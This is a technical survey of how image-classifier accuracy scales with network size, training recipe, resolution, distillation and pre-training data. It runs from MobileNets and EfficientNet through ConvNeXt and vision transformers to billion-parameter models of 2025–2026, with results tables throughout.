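"MobileNets" (2017) also tested thinner versions of its network, with fewer channels in every layer. ImageNet accuracy was 50.6% at 41 million multiply-adds, 63.7% at 149 million, 68.4% at 325 million and 70.6% at 569 million. Each doubling of arithmetic added about 7 points between the two smallest networks but only about 2.7 between the two largest, so returns diminished even among networks small enough for a phone. Thinning also worked better than removing layers. A version with five fewer separable layers scored 65.3%, with about as many multiply-adds as the thinned network that scored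 68.4%.

### Compound scaling

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, asked the opposite question. Given a good small network and more computation to spend, how much should go to depth, how much to width and how much to resolution? They proposed raising all three together:

depth × α^φ, width × β^φ, resolution × γ^φ, where α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

The constraint squares the width and resolution terms because the number of operations grows with the square of each. Under this constraint, adding one to φ roughly doubles the operations. φ therefore sets the total number of operations, and α, β and γ set how to divide them among depth, width and resolution.

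To find a starting network, Tan and Le ran an automated search over designs that rewarded accuracy and penalised operations, with a target of 400 million multiply-adds. The resulting network, EfficientNet-B0, consists mostly of blocks that widen the channels with 1x1 filters, apply depthwise filters, and narrow the channels again, with a squeeze-and-excitation branch in each. They then fixed φ at 1, tried a small grid of values around B0, and found that α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15 worked best, which makes α·β²·γ² about 1.92. Keeping these values, they raised φ to produce B1 to B7. They conceded that a search around a large network might find better factors, but it would have taken far too much computation.

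To check the rule, they also scaled one dimension at a time, spending roughly four times the original arithmetic in every case.

| Change | EfficientNet-B0, top-1 | ResNet-50, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 76.0% |
| Four times the depth | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| Twice the width | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| Twice the resolution | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| All three, moderately | 81.1% | 78.8% |

Tan and Le argue that depth, width and resolution depend on one another. A larger picture spreads each object over more grid positions, so the network needs more layers before one unit can respond to the whole object, and more channels to record the finer detail. Scaling all three together beats scaling the best single dimension by 2.0 points on B0 but only 0.7 on ResNet-50, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from B0 and not from the rule.

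### What each doubling bought, from B0 to B7

The EfficientNets give the clearest evidence from this period of how accuracy changes with size, because one team scaled one design by one rule. The last two columns below are calculated from Tan and Le's figures. From B0 to B1, for example, operations grow 1.8-fold, or 0.84 of a doubling, and accuracy rises by 2.0 points, which is 2.4 points per doubling.

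| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 accuracy | Points gained per doubling of operations | Share of remaining errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 5.3 | 0.39 | 77.1% | – | – |
| B1 | 7.8 | 0.70 | 79.1% | 2.4 | 10% |
| B2 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 80.1% | 1.8 | 9% |
| B3 | 12 | 1.8 | 81.6% | 1.8 | 9% |
| B4 | 19 | 4.2 | 82.9% | 1.1 | 6% |
| B5 | 30 | 9.9 | 83.6% | 0.6 | 3% |
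| B6 | 43 | 19 | 84.0% | 0.4 | 2% |
| B7 | 66 | 37 | 84.3% | 0.3 | 2% |

The last column falls to a fifth of its starting value. It would stay constant if error followed a power law in compute, so returns here diminish faster than under a power law. B7 uses 18 billion more multiply-adds per image than B6 and makes about 31 fewer mistakes in every 10,000 images.

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) found the same bend in a different family of networks. It trained ResNets of 26 to 400 layers at many widths and resolutions, and error followed a rough power law in the number of operations for the smaller networks but not for the larger ones. Both teams trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the bend may reflect the fixed dataset as much as the networks. Mislabeled validation images could also contribute.

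B7 scored 84.3%, the same as a version of AmoebaNet with 557 million parameters, 8.4 times as many as B7. AmoebaNet is a convolutional design that also came out of an automated search. Engineers at Google trained this version with GPipe, a software library they had built to split one network across several chips. According to *GPipe* (2018), a single chip could train an AmoebaNet of at most 82 million parameters. On one processor core, B7 took 3.1 seconds per image and the larger network took 19 seconds.

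Tan and Le attributed the result of that comparison partly to training settings "customized for EfficientNet", though it is often cited as a win for design over size.

### How much of the gain was training

To measure the effect of training, Bello and colleagues changed only the training recipe of a ResNet-200, a deeper relative of the 2015 networks, and kept its design and 256-pixel images the same. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two small design changes, squeeze-and-excitation branches and a revised way of shrinking the grid, then raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for nearly three quarters of the total improvement.

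Recipes are hard to compare piece by piece because the effect of each step depends on the others. Lengthening training from 90 passes through the data to 350 lowered accuracy by half a point at first, because the network overfitted. Longer training helped only after the team added regularisation, such as label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class a little below 100%. Dropout also lowered accuracy until the team reduced weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. That reduction raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

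The best way to use extra computation also depended on the recipe. Widening the network worked best with 10 passes through the data, but deepening it worked much better with 350. Bello and colleagues concluded that it is unsafe to extrapolate scaling factors from a small network, as EfficientNet does, and that EfficientNet raises the resolution too fast. Their rescaled ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNets while training 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. One equalled EfficientNet-B6's accuracy at 2.7 times the speed, despite having 164 million parameters to B6's 43 million and using 1.8 times as many operations. EfficientNets are slower because their depthwise filters do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory, and TPUs are much better at arithmetic than at fetching.

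In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained ResNet-50, the network that most papers use as a baseline. They kept the architecture unchanged, tested at 224 pixels, and used no extra data or distillation. Published scores for the network already ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%. With 600 passes through the training data, a different loss function and optimiser, and heavy augmentation, it reached 80.4%. Their shortest recipe, which took 15 hours on four GPUs, still gave 78.1%.

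They then trained other networks with the same recipes, unadjusted. ResNet-152 rose from 78.3% to 82.0%, but EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 77.0% and EfficientNet-B4 fell from 82.9% to 82.4% at best. The older networks had the most to gain because nobody had yet tuned modern training for them. These results change the comparisons in Tan and Le's tables. There, B4 is 6.7 points above a ResNet-50 that uses the same number of operations, but the retrained ResNet-50 is only 2.5 points behind. The small B1 is also above ResNet-152 in the tables, but the retrained ResNet-152 beats it by about three points.

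Even when two networks are trained with the same recipe, the choice of recipe can change which one is more accurate. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 was more accurate under the recipe they had tuned for it (79.9% to 79.6%), but DeiT-S was more accurate under the recipe they had tuned for DeiT-S (80.4% to 79.2%). They also trained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so a lead of a few tenths of a point from one run per network is weak evidence that one network is better.

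A training recipe tuned on a small network tends to understate the benefit of size, because larger networks need more regularisation. With Wightman and colleagues' 300-pass recipe, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 gained 2.0 points. When they strengthened the regularisation for ResNet-152 alone, the gain was 2.6 points.

PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) breaks the other well-known ResNet-50 result, 80.9% accuracy, into steps. Starting from 76.1%, longer training added 1.8 points, retuned weight decay added 0.5, and ten other changes added between 0.1 and 0.4 each. The PyTorch team called this an idealised path and warned that the figure for longer training overstates its effect, since extra passes through the training data do little for the old recipe on its own. One step added 0.2 points without any training, by resizing each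 test image to 232 pixels instead of 256 before cropping the centre.

### ConvNeXt, or changing the design with the recipe held still

By 2022 many researchers credited vision transformers' lead over convolutional networks to attention, the operation by which a transformer's image patches exchange information. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) tested this by changing a ResNet-50 step by step, without adding attention, until it resembled a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that applies attention only within local windows.

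Training ResNet-50 with the transformers' recipe raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. "A ConvNet for the 2020s" then kept that recipe fixed, and the number of operations roughly constant, while changing the design. Rebalancing the number of blocks at each grid size gave 79.4%. Cutting the image into 4x4 patches at the input changed almost nothing. Depthwise filters with more channels brought accuracy to 80.5% but used somewhat more operations. Enlarging the depthwise filters from 3x3 to 7x7 recovered 0.7 points lost in a preparatory change, and filters beyond 7x7 did not help. Using one nonlinear step per block, as transformers do, added another 0.7 points. After a few smaller changes to normalisation and to how the network shrinks the grid, the resulting network, ConvNeXt-T, reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for the Swin Transformer of equal size.

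On this accounting, training contributed 2.7 points and design 3.2, but the split depends on the training recipe. A ResNet-50 trained for 600 passes with its own recipe reaches 80.4% to 80.9%, which would leave little more than a point for the design. ConvNeXt-T had only 300 passes, so the design's true contribution probably lies between the two estimates.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Top-1 accuracy |
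|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | ResNet-200 design, 256-pixel images | Training length, schedule, augmentation, regularisation | 79.0% → 82.2% |
| Wightman and colleagues | ResNet-50 design, 224-pixel test images | Training length, loss, optimiser, augmentation | 76.1% → 80.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet-50 design, 224-pixel test images | Much the same, plus resizing at test time | 76.1% → 80.9% |
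| Liu and colleagues | Recipe, and roughly the operations | Design | 78.8% → 82.0% |

A published accuracy therefore depends on at least four things: architecture, training recipe, resolution and data. ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters, scores 83.8% with 224-pixel images and 85.1% with 384-pixel images when trained on ImageNet alone. Training first on the wider ImageNet collection of about 14 million images raises those scores to 85.8% and 86.8%. Changing only resolution and data thus moves the score by three points, which is as wide as the gap between EfficientNet-B3 and an EfficientNet that uses twenty times the operations.

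Any chart that plots record accuracy against model size by year fails to isolate the effect of size, because later networks were usually larger and also had better recipes, larger images and more data. Comparisons within one study, such as VGG at different depths or the EfficientNets above, are safer, but they are still biased if the team tuned its recipe at one size.

### Distillation

All these methods train a network on labels, while distillation trains it on the outputs of another network, usually a larger one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its standard form. It builds on the observation that the probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information that the labels lack. For example, a classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability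 is still many times higher than the one it gives to a carrot.

A classifier turns its raw score z for each class into a probability q with the softmax function, here with an extra number T, the temperature:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If the teacher gives a picture scores of 8 for red fox, 4 for grey fox and 0 for water bottle, the probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, which is close to a plain label. At T = 4 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so a student can learn from the resemblance between the two foxes.

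Training then repeats a short cycle. The teacher processes an image, and its scores become soft targets at the chosen temperature. The student, a smaller network, processes the image and softens its own scores at the same temperature. The training program adjusts the student, never the teacher, to reduce

loss = (1 − λ) × T² × CE(teacher at T, student at T) + λ × CE(true label, student at 1)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ is a small weight on the true label. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the soft targets' effect on the student's weights by about the same factor. After training, the student runs without the teacher at T = 1.

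Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test digits when it learned from labels, and 74 when it learned from a larger network that made 67. They also removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the larger network's probabilities on other digits. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against that class, using the test set to choose the correction.

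Results on ImageNet were less consistent at first. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports that as teachers grew larger and more accurate, their students improved for a while and then got worse. One explanation it offers is that a very accurate and confident teacher produces probabilities close to plain labels, which leaves the student little extra to learn.

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, argued that the usual procedure was at fault. They treated the task as copying a function. The student should match the teacher's output on any input whatever, including distorted ones, as long as both see exactly the same input. They dropped the true labels and used only the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

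loss = Σ_i p_i × log(p_i / q_i), with p from the teacher and q from the student

Beyer and colleagues used a double-width ResNet-152, trained on the larger ImageNet collection, as the teacher for a ResNet-50. The teacher scored 83.0% and needed about ten times as much computation as the student. At every training step they cropped an image at random, often blended it with a second image, and gave the same result to both networks. Many earlier projects had saved computation by calculating the teacher's answers once per image in advance. When Beyer and colleagues did that, the student started to overfit after 600 passes through the training data.

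When the student and teacher saw identical inputs, the student kept improving with longer training, from 80.3% after 300 passes through ImageNet to 81.5% after 1,200, 82.2% after 4,800 and 82.3% after 9,600. With a stronger teacher, which averaged two versions of the large network, it reached 82.8%. Beyer and colleagues list the same score for a ResNet-152 that Bello and colleagues had trained without a teacher. The stronger teacher gave a better student at every training length tested, so the 2019 finding does not hold in general. A ResNet-50 trained on the true labels with the same long schedule and blending overfitted and did much worse, so the recipe alone does not explain the student's accuracy.

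The small network needs little computation to run, but training it took 9,600 passes through the data, each of which put every image through both the teacher and the student. If the teacher needs ten times as much computation per image, the whole run takes about 6.6 × 10^20 multiply-adds, some 460 times the standard 90-pass training of a ResNet-50. A better optimiser reduced the number of passes needed by a factor of four. The student also benefits indirectly from the millions of extra images that the teacher was trained on. Distillation thus moves the extra computation of a large network from use to training, which makes sense for a classifier that will process billions of images and much less for one that will process a few thousand. More recent teachers have billions of parameters. Whether a student that matches its teacher's accuracy also matches its explanations is a separate question.

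### Small classifiers now

By 2022, design, recipe, distillation and extra data had each pushed networks of about four billion multiply-adds to nearly the same place.

| Network | What improved it | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original style of training | 25.6 | 4.1 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch's 2021 recipe | 25.6 | 4.1 | 80.9% |
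| ConvNeXt-T | Design and recipe | 29 | 4.5 | 82.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Distillation, 9,600 passes | about 26 | 4.1 | 82.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Automated search, 380-pixel images | 19 | 4.2 | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | The same, plus 14 million images | 29 | 4.5 | 82.9% |

The gain of nearly seven points over the original ResNet-50 is about as large as the gain from B0 to B7, and it needed almost no extra arithmetic at run time. Larger networks benefited too. ConvNeXt-S, with 50 million parameters and the same pre-training, scores 84.6%, slightly more than the AmoebaNet with 557 million. A larger network can also be faster. ConvNeXt-L has three times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B7 and the same 84.3% accuracy, but on the same graphics chip it classifies 147 images per second against B7's 55.

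Work on small classifiers since then has concentrated on measured speed. *Beyond MACs* (2026) examines when to merge the depthwise filters central to MobileNet back into an ordinary convolution, which does more arithmetic but can run faster on the chip. Whether it is faster depends on the grid size and the number of channels.

*CPUBone* (2026) presents a family of classifiers for processors that can do little work in parallel, and reports how long they take to classify one image on a Raspberry Pi 5, a Pixel 7 Pro phone and an Intel desktop processor. The smallest, B0, is 3.9 points more accurate on ImageNet than EfficientFormerV2-S0, an earlier small network that takes one and a half times as long on the Raspberry Pi and four times as long on the phone. Among the larger models, CPUBone-B3 is 0.6 points more accurate than RepViT-M2.3 and considerably faster on all three processors.

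FasterNet-T1, designed partly for speed on ordinary processors, is slightly faster than CPUBone-B0 on the Intel chip, but it is 1.4 points less accurate and takes 76% longer on the phone. In 2026, the best small classifier at a given speed can depend on the processor.

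## 2017 to 2026: larger datasets and vision models with billions of parameters

Most of the networks described so far learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Making these networks larger improved accuracy less and less, but ConvNeXt-B gained two percentage points when its designers pretrained it on about 14 million images. Google and Facebook own far larger image collections, and by then their researchers had spent five years testing how much more accuracy such collections could add.

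### Pre-training on 300 million images

JFT-300M, an internal Google collection, holds 300 million images and 375 million labels in 18,291 classes. About a fifth of the labels are wrong, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, pre-trained a ResNet-101 on the full set and on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. They then used each network as the starting point for an object detector, a program that draws a labelled box around each object in a picture. The detector's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of images:

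accuracy = p + q × log(images)

Under this formula, every tripling of the data adds the same number of points. Going from 100 to 300 million images gives about the same gain as going from 10 to 30 million, but takes ten times as many new images. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because it rises without limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It fitted best when Sun and colleagues froze most of the network after pre-training, although fine-tuning gave higher accuracy at every dataset size.

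The size of the network may also have limited the results. *How much data do you need?* (2024) reports Sun and colleagues' conclusion that only a higher-capacity model could make full use of 300 million images. Pre-training even ResNet-101 took two months on 50 graphics chips. A year after Sun and colleagues' study, Facebook researchers found the same logarithmic growth with Instagram photographs, using the hashtags as labels.

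Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, pre-trained much larger ResNets and fine-tuned them on more than 20 other datasets with one simple recipe. Their largest network, a ResNet-152 with four times the usual width, has 928 million parameters and was pre-trained on 300 million images. Fine-tuned on ImageNet, it reached 87.5% top-1 accuracy, about three points more than EfficientNet-B7 trained on ImageNet alone. Fine-tuned on only ten labelled ImageNet images per class, it reached 76.8%, slightly more than the original ResNet-50 trained on all 1.28 million.

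### How a vision transformer works

The largest image classifiers were still convolutional in 2020, while language researchers had moved to the transformer, a design from 2017 for machine translation. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer, or ViT, starts by cutting the picture into square patches. A picture of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives

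N = (H × W) / P² patches,

so a 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned matrix turns them into a list of D numbers, called a token, where D is 768 in ViT-B, 1,024 in ViT-L and 1,280 in ViT-H. The network also adds a "class token", which belongs to no patch and will collect the information for the final decision.

A token doesn't yet show where its patch came from, so the network adds to it a learned list of numbers for that position. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left these numbers out, the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 (the "16" is the patch width) fell from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test with five labelled images per ImageNet class. They also tried several schemes that describe rows and columns explicitly and found no real benefit. The network learned the layout by itself, giving nearby patches similar position numbers.

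The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in ViT-B, 24 in ViT-L and 32 in ViT-H. Each layer begins with attention. Every token i produces a query q, a key k and a value v, which are shorter lists of numbers, and the layer compares its query with the keys of all tokens:

A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √D_h)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij × v_j

Dividing by the square root of D_h, the length of each query, keeps the products from growing with that length. The weights A_ij add up to 1 for each token. If the query from a patch with a fox's ear matches the key from a patch with its muzzle, the muzzle's value gets a large weight in the output for the ear's token. A layer runs several such comparisons, called heads, in parallel. It then puts each token separately through a small network of two fully connected layers. Both steps have residual connections. After the last layer, a linear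 classifier turns the class token into class scores.

The cost of a layer has one part that grows in proportion to the number of tokens and one that grows with its square:

12 × N × D² + 2 × N² × D multiply-adds

In a transformer layer with N tokens of width D, the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and outputs take 4ND² multiply-adds, and the two-layer network, which is four times as wide inside, takes 8ND². Comparing all pairs of tokens takes another N²D, as does mixing their values. For ViT-B/16 with 197 tokens, the ND² terms total about 1.39 billion per layer and the N²D terms about 0.06 billion, so all 12 layers need about 17.4 billion.

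The quadratic term is therefore small at ordinary picture sizes. Raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels gives 2.9 times as many patches and requires 3.2 times as much computation. The two terms become equal only when N is six times D, which for ViT-B/16 means a picture nearly 1,100 pixels wide. Dosovitskiy and colleagues timed their networks on Google's chips and found that the quadratic growth barely showed, even for the largest models at the highest resolutions.

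### Large transformers on small and large datasets

Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same anywhere in an image. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all of this from examples. To measure how many examples it needs, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained the same architectures on three datasets and fine-tuned them on ImageNet with 384-pixel images.

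| Pre-training data | ViT-B/16 (86 million parameters) | ViT-L/16 (307 million) | ViT-H/14 (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 77.9% | 76.5% | – |
| Wider ImageNet, 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M, 300 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When pretrained on 1.3 million images, the vision transformer ViT-L/16 was less accurate than ViT-B/16 despite having 3.6 times the parameters, and BiT's ResNets beat both. With 300 million images, each larger transformer was more accurate, and the best of them beat the ResNets. Going from 14 to 300 million images raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16, the smallest network, by only 0.2 points.

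A second experiment tested the same idea without extra regularisation, on random subsets of JFT-300M. ViT-B/32, which runs slightly faster than ResNet-50, did much worse than ResNet-50 when trained on 9 million images but better when trained on 90 million or more. The same reversal occurred between ViT-L/16 and a double-width ResNet-152.

The result on 1.3 million images depended partly on the training recipe. The small transformer DeiT-S, trained on ImageNet alone with strong augmentation, later beat the four times larger ViT-B/16 in the table. The ranking of the networks on small data was less fixed than it looked in 2020, though the transformer still needed the stronger recipe to compensate for lacking the assumptions about images that are built into convolution.

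Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared designs by pre-training compute. On JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 reached 87.1% accuracy with about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, and a ResNet-200 of triple width reached 87.2% with 3.3 × 10^21. Across five test datasets, the transformers needed two to four times less compute for the same accuracy. Putting a small ResNet in front of the transformer helped at low compute budgets. One such hybrid reached 84.9% with half the compute that ViT-B/16 needed to reach 84.2%. At the size of ViT-L/16, hybrids and pure transformers performed equally well, which suggests that built-in assumptions about images help most when a network is small.

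Convolutional networks later matched the compute efficiency of vision transformers. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reports results for NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, pre-trained on about four billion JFT images. After fine-tuning, they matched published vision transformers that had used similar amounts of compute, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNets that lost to transformers in 2020 were an older design, so the earlier gap may have come as much from years of design improvements as from attention.

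### A scaling law with a floor

In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) varied model size, data and training time together, training transformers of 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. The largest dataset was JFT-3B, a bigger version of JFT-300M with about 30,000 labels. The table gives their results with a linear classifier fitted to the frozen network on ten labelled images per ImageNet class. Each score is the best at any training length, and the last two columns are calculated from the scores at 3 billion images.

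| Model | Parameters (millions) | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion | Points gained per doubling of parameters | Share of remaining errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 | 51.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.1% | – | – |
| S/16 | 22 | 66.5% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 7.8 | 18% |
| B/16 | 86 | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 4.7 | 16% |
| L/16 | 303 | 72.2% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 2.6 | 12% |
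| g/14 | 1,011 | – | – | – | 84.5% | 1.7 | 10% |
| G/14 | 1,843 | – | – | – | 84.9% | 0.5 | 3% |

Training on a hundred times more data raised the accuracy of the small Vision Transformer Ti/16 by half a percentage point and that of the larger L/16 by more than nine. When trained on 30 million images, L/16 barely beat a network with less than a third of its parameters, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% after 400,000 training steps to 67.2% after 4 million.

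Larger networks also learned more from each image. Ti/16 needed nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to reach the same ten-image accuracy, and about 20 times as many when Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned both. L/16 does about 49 times as much arithmetic per image, but it was still more accurate at equal compute, even when compute was limited. It scored 57.7% after 30,000 steps, while Ti/16 scored about 50% after about 1.5 million steps, which take the same amount of arithmetic.

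Zhai and colleagues plotted the best error at each level of compute. Over more than two orders of magnitude the points followed the power law from the first section, but the curve flattened at both ends. They added a constant for each:

error = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

C is the training compute, in days of one TPU core. As before, a sets the level of the error and b sets how steeply it falls. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. It flattens the curve at high compute, because more compute can shrink only the part of the error above c. One reason c is above zero is that some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous.

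The constant d flattens the curve when compute, C, is small. Without d, the formula gives an error above 100% at small enough C, but even a program that always guesses the most common class gets some answers right. Adding d keeps the error finite at zero compute.

Made-up constants show the effect of the floor. Let a be 20%, b 0.3, c 5% and d 0.01. The error is then 25% with one unit of compute, 15% with ten, 10% with a hundred, 7.5% with a thousand and 6.3% with ten thousand. Each tenfold increase halves the part of the error above the floor, as in a plain power law, but the share of the total error it removes falls from 40% to 33%, 25% and 16%. The share removed also fell from EfficientNet-B0 to B7 and in the table above.

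The same law fitted networks trained on 1 to 13 million public images, so it does not depend on Google's private data. It fitted less well on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and Zhai and colleagues warned that it might not hold for other designs or beyond the sizes they tested. The law describes the best networks at each compute budget. Keeping up with it requires a larger network whenever the budget grows, because training a small network for longer soon stops helping.

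### ViT-G/14 and the fine-tuned record

ViT-G/14, the largest network in the study, has 1.84 billion parameters and needs 965 billion operations to process one 224-pixel image. After fine-tuning, it reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. An EfficientNet with about 480 million parameters, also trained on JFT images, had set the previous record of 90.2%. ViT-G/14 improved on it by a quarter of a percentage point with roughly four times as many parameters.

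With ten labelled images per class, ViT-G/14 scored more than five points above the older ViT-H/14, but size explains only part of that lead. Zhai and colleagues found that applying much stronger weight decay to the final layer alone greatly improves results on tests with few labels. Switching from JFT-300M to JFT-3B also added about a point at every model size, even before a network had seen 300 million images. With both changes, L/16 scored 81.5%, more than the older ViT-H/14, which has twice the parameters.

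Results on other test sets were mixed. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and settings, ViT-G/14 scored 70.5%, compared with 58.7% for BiT's largest ResNet. In the ten-image test on bird species, it scored 88.8%, one percentage point less than the smaller g/14.

CoCa, a 2022 Google model that learned from captions as well as labels, raised the fine-tuned ImageNet score to 91.0%. In *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023), Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to depth, width and the width of the two-layer network inside each block, then used them to choose the best shape for a given amount of compute. Their SoViT-400m has about 400 million parameters, less than a quarter of ViT-G/14's, and reached 90.3% after fine-tuning. Comparisons of very large networks need to account for shape, since a badly shaped network can waste most of its parameters.

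### From 22 billion parameters back to 2 billion

Until 2023 the largest ordinary vision transformer, ViT-e, had 4 billion parameters, while the largest language models had more than 100 billion. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a much larger vision transformer stably. The resulting model, ViT-22B, scored 89.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe, compared with 89.0% for ViT-G/14, which has one-twelfth as many parameters. ViT-G/14's higher score of 90.45% came from fine-tuning, so it isn't comparable.

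Nobody has reported a much better linear-probe score since, but other teams have come close with far smaller networks. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists results for many of them. Meta's Perception Encoder (2025), which has about 1.9 billion parameters and was trained to match images to captions, scored 89.3%. Google's SigLIP 2, with about a billion parameters and similar training, scored 89.1%. EVA-CLIP, also trained on captions, scored 87.9% with 18 billion parameters.

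DINOv3, another Meta model from 2025, has 7 billion parameters and was trained without labels or captions. It was trained by self-distillation, which *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same picture, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion images selected from about 17 billion, and it scored 88.4%. Its predecessor DINOv2, with roughly a sixth of the parameters, scored 87.3%. Web-DINO, which also has 7 billion parameters and was also trained without text, scored 85.9%. Across these teams, the choice of images and the training method mattered more than the parameter count.

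Mishra and colleagues' own model, Xray-Visual, has about 2 billion parameters and scored 89.3%. They trained it at Meta on more than 10 billion captioned images from Facebook and Instagram, plus billions of videos. The model first learned to reconstruct images with three quarters of their patches hidden, then to predict hashtags, and finally to match images to captions.

Xray-Visual also uses less computation per image. Other leading models divide each image into 1,024 patches for this test. Xray-Visual starts with 576 and, at three points in the network, discards those that receive the least attention from the class token, until 288 remain. With the same method, a smaller ViT-B/16 could process 288-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones. Its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 83.6%, and it ran a quarter faster.

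Selecting the data had a larger effect than any change to the network. Captions mention common things far more often than rare ones. Resampling the images to balance the concepts raised a ViT-B's linear-probe accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7% with the same number of training steps.

### Gains from one size to the next

The next table compares model sizes within one family and separates the three ways of testing. The first two rows come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, and the others from Mishra and colleagues. Gains per doubling are calculated from the scores and parameter counts.

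| Test | Models compared | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy | Points per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | ViT-B/16 → ViT-L/16, 300 million images | 86 → 307 million | 84.2% → 87.1% | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuned | ViT-L/16 → ViT-H/14, 300 million images | 307 → 632 million | 87.1% → 88.1% | 0.9 |
| Linear probe | Perception Encoder L → G | 0.3 → 1.9 billion | 87.6% → 89.2% | 0.6 |
| Linear probe | Xray-Visual L → 2B | 0.3 → 2 billion | 87.9% → 89.3% | 0.5 |
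| Linear probe | ViT-G → ViT-e | 1.8 → 4 billion | 89.0% → 89.3% | 0.3 |
| Linear probe | ViT-e → ViT-22B | 4 → 22 billion | 89.3% → 89.5% | 0.1 |
| Zero-shot | Xray-Visual L → H | 0.3 → 0.8 billion | 83.1% → 83.3% | 0.2 |

Size probably matters more than the zero-shot row suggests, because both networks learned by distillation from 2-billion-parameter teachers, which helps the smaller one more. In an earlier trial without distillation, going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-H/14 raised zero-shot accuracy from 72.2% to 79.1% and linear-probe accuracy from 83.1% to 87.0%. The larger network classified 30 images per second on one graphics chip, and the smaller one classified 227.

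Increasing a model's size improves accuracy more on harder tests. Between ViT-G and ViT-22B, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.5 points, which removed about 5% of the errors. On ObjectNet it rose from 69.6% to 74.3%, which removed 15%. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and accuracy there rose from 78.8% to 83.8%, which removed 24%. Gains this large would be hard to achieve on ImageNet, where few errors remain.

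Other tasks show the same pattern. The larger Perception Encoder beat the smaller one by 1.6 points on ImageNet but by 4.6 on Kinetics, a test of recognising actions in video. On one of Meta's own tasks, matching Instagram videos to advertisements on similar subjects, the larger model scored 63.2 and the smaller 56.1, where guessing would score 50. But suitable training helped more than size on this task. An Xray-Visual model with 300 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the larger Perception Encoder, scored 67.0 after training on Meta's own images with a language model as its text encoder.

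### Extra depth in ViT-L

In very deep transformers, the attention weights of successive late layers become nearly identical, so the extra layers add little. Residual connections do not fully fix this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues deepened an 8-layer transformer step by step and measured clear gains up to 64 layers, but the gains were already shrinking after 16 layers.

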